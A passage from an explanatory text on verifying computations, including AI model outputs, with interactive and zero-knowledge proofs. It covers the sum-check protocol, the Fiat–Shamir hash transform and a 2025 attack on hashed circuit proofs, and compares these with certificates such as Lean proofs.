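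If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the last entry, the verifier would have started from 106, and the true polynomial would have failed the test.

Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns takes nearly 70 billion multiplications by the standard method. The protocol checks the result in 12 rounds, and the verifier's main task is to read the tables. The verifier doesn't need to read the model's parameters if the provider publishes a cryptographic *commitment* to them, a short string that fixes the numbers without revealing them. The provider then proves each value that the verifier needs against the commitment. The operations between the multiplications, such as turning scores into probabilities, need additional protocols, which account for much of the computation.

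Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) reduced the time for GPT-2, a model about a hundredth of that size, to under 25 seconds. Running either model without a proof takes a small fraction of that time, and the leading models of 2026 are far larger. Such proofs therefore still take too much computation for ordinary conversations, but a regulator could occasionally ask for one on a randomly chosen answer.

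Such a proof would not help the manager decide whether her rota exists. If the model wrongly replies that it doesn't, the provider can still prove with near certainty that this model produced that reply from her question, down to every multiplication. To learn that the answer is right, she needs a proof about the rota rather than about how the model arrived at its reply.

### Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash

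Systems for proving a model's output usually avoid a separate conversation with each customer by using a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. Shamir later proved IP = PSPACE. Whenever the verifier would send a random value, the prover instead computes one by applying a *hash function* to everything in the proof so far. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The prover can therefore write both sides of the conversation alone, and anyone can later recompute the hashes and run the verifier's tests.

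This works only for public-coin protocols, since the prover has to compute every value itself. Because no coins are tossed, later readers don't have to trust a coin-tosser, as they would with an ordinary transcript of a QBF protocol.

In exchange, soundness no longer holds against every prover. A prover facing a live verifier gets one random value for each polynomial it sends. With a hash, it can compute the value for a false polynomial in private and change the polynomial if that value would expose the lie. If the polynomials have degree 2 and the field has 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, a false polynomial agrees with the true one at the next value with probability at most about 2⁻⁶⁰. That is negligible in a live session, but a thousand computers each trying a billion polynomials a second would be likely to find a successful lie in about two weeks. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the same search would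 take about 400 million times the age of the universe. A prover with unlimited computing power would succeed in any field, which is why cryptographers call these proofs *arguments*.

The usual security proofs also treat the hash function as truly random, which no program can be. In January 2025, *How to Prove False Statements*, by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, showed that this difference matters in practice. It attacks a hashed version of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's circuit protocol, of a kind that working systems used.

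The attack relies on a circuit that computes the hash function. Suppose the circuit has two outputs, and the prover falsely claims that both are 0. The verifier treats the claimed and true outputs as polynomials and compares them at a single value r, which comes from the hash. If the circuit can compute r, it can output r and r − 1. The polynomial with these values at 0 and 1 is r − X, which is 0 at X = r and so matches the false claim there. The prover can answer honestly from then on, and the verifier accepts. The attack would fail against a live verifier that chose r at random after the prover made its claim, because the circuit could not compute r in advance.

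Khovratovich and colleagues showed that, for any circuit and any output, they can build another circuit that computes the same function but lets a prover "prove" that output, whether or not it is true. Someone who relies on a proof of this kind therefore has to know where the circuit came from. If a provider can choose how to describe its own model as a circuit, a customer can't rule out the attack by testing that circuit, even if it is correct on a thousand inputs. Using a hash function too complex for the circuit to compute would block this form of the attack.

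### Certificates and interactive proofs compared

The table compares the three kinds of proof for claims that have no known short certificate, such as the claim that no rota exists.

| | Certificate | Interactive proof | Proof with hashed coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Can be exponential in the length of the claim | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Checking time | Grows with the certificate | Polynomial in the length of the claim | Polynomial in the length of the claim |
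| Chance of accepting a false claim | None | Tiny, whatever the prover's power | Tiny, if the prover's power is limited and the hash acts like a random function |
| Third parties can check it | Yes | Only if they trust the coin tosser | Yes |
| Prover must be available | No | Yes | No |

All three also depend on a correct checking program and a faithful formal statement.

A certificate was the obvious choice for the Navier–Stokes theorem. OpenAI posted the Lean proof once, and any mathematician with a computer could check it without the company's cooperation. With an interactive proof, OpenAI would have had to run its prover again for each sceptic. Unlike a rejection in the sum-check protocol, a failed Lean check shows which step failed, so the model can repair it and try again. A Lean proof, however tedious, can also help a reader understand why the theorem is true.

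Interactive proofs have the advantage when the certificate is too long to send or read. Couillard and colleagues cite petabyte-sized certificates as a reason for their work on solvers with interactive certification. Schur Number Five shows why such solvers haven't replaced certificates yet. The claim about 161 has 805 variables, one for each pairing of a number and a colour, so the textbook sum-check prover would have to add up 2⁸⁰⁵ values. Heule's solvers avoided nearly all of that work through the steps recorded in the two-petabyte certificate.
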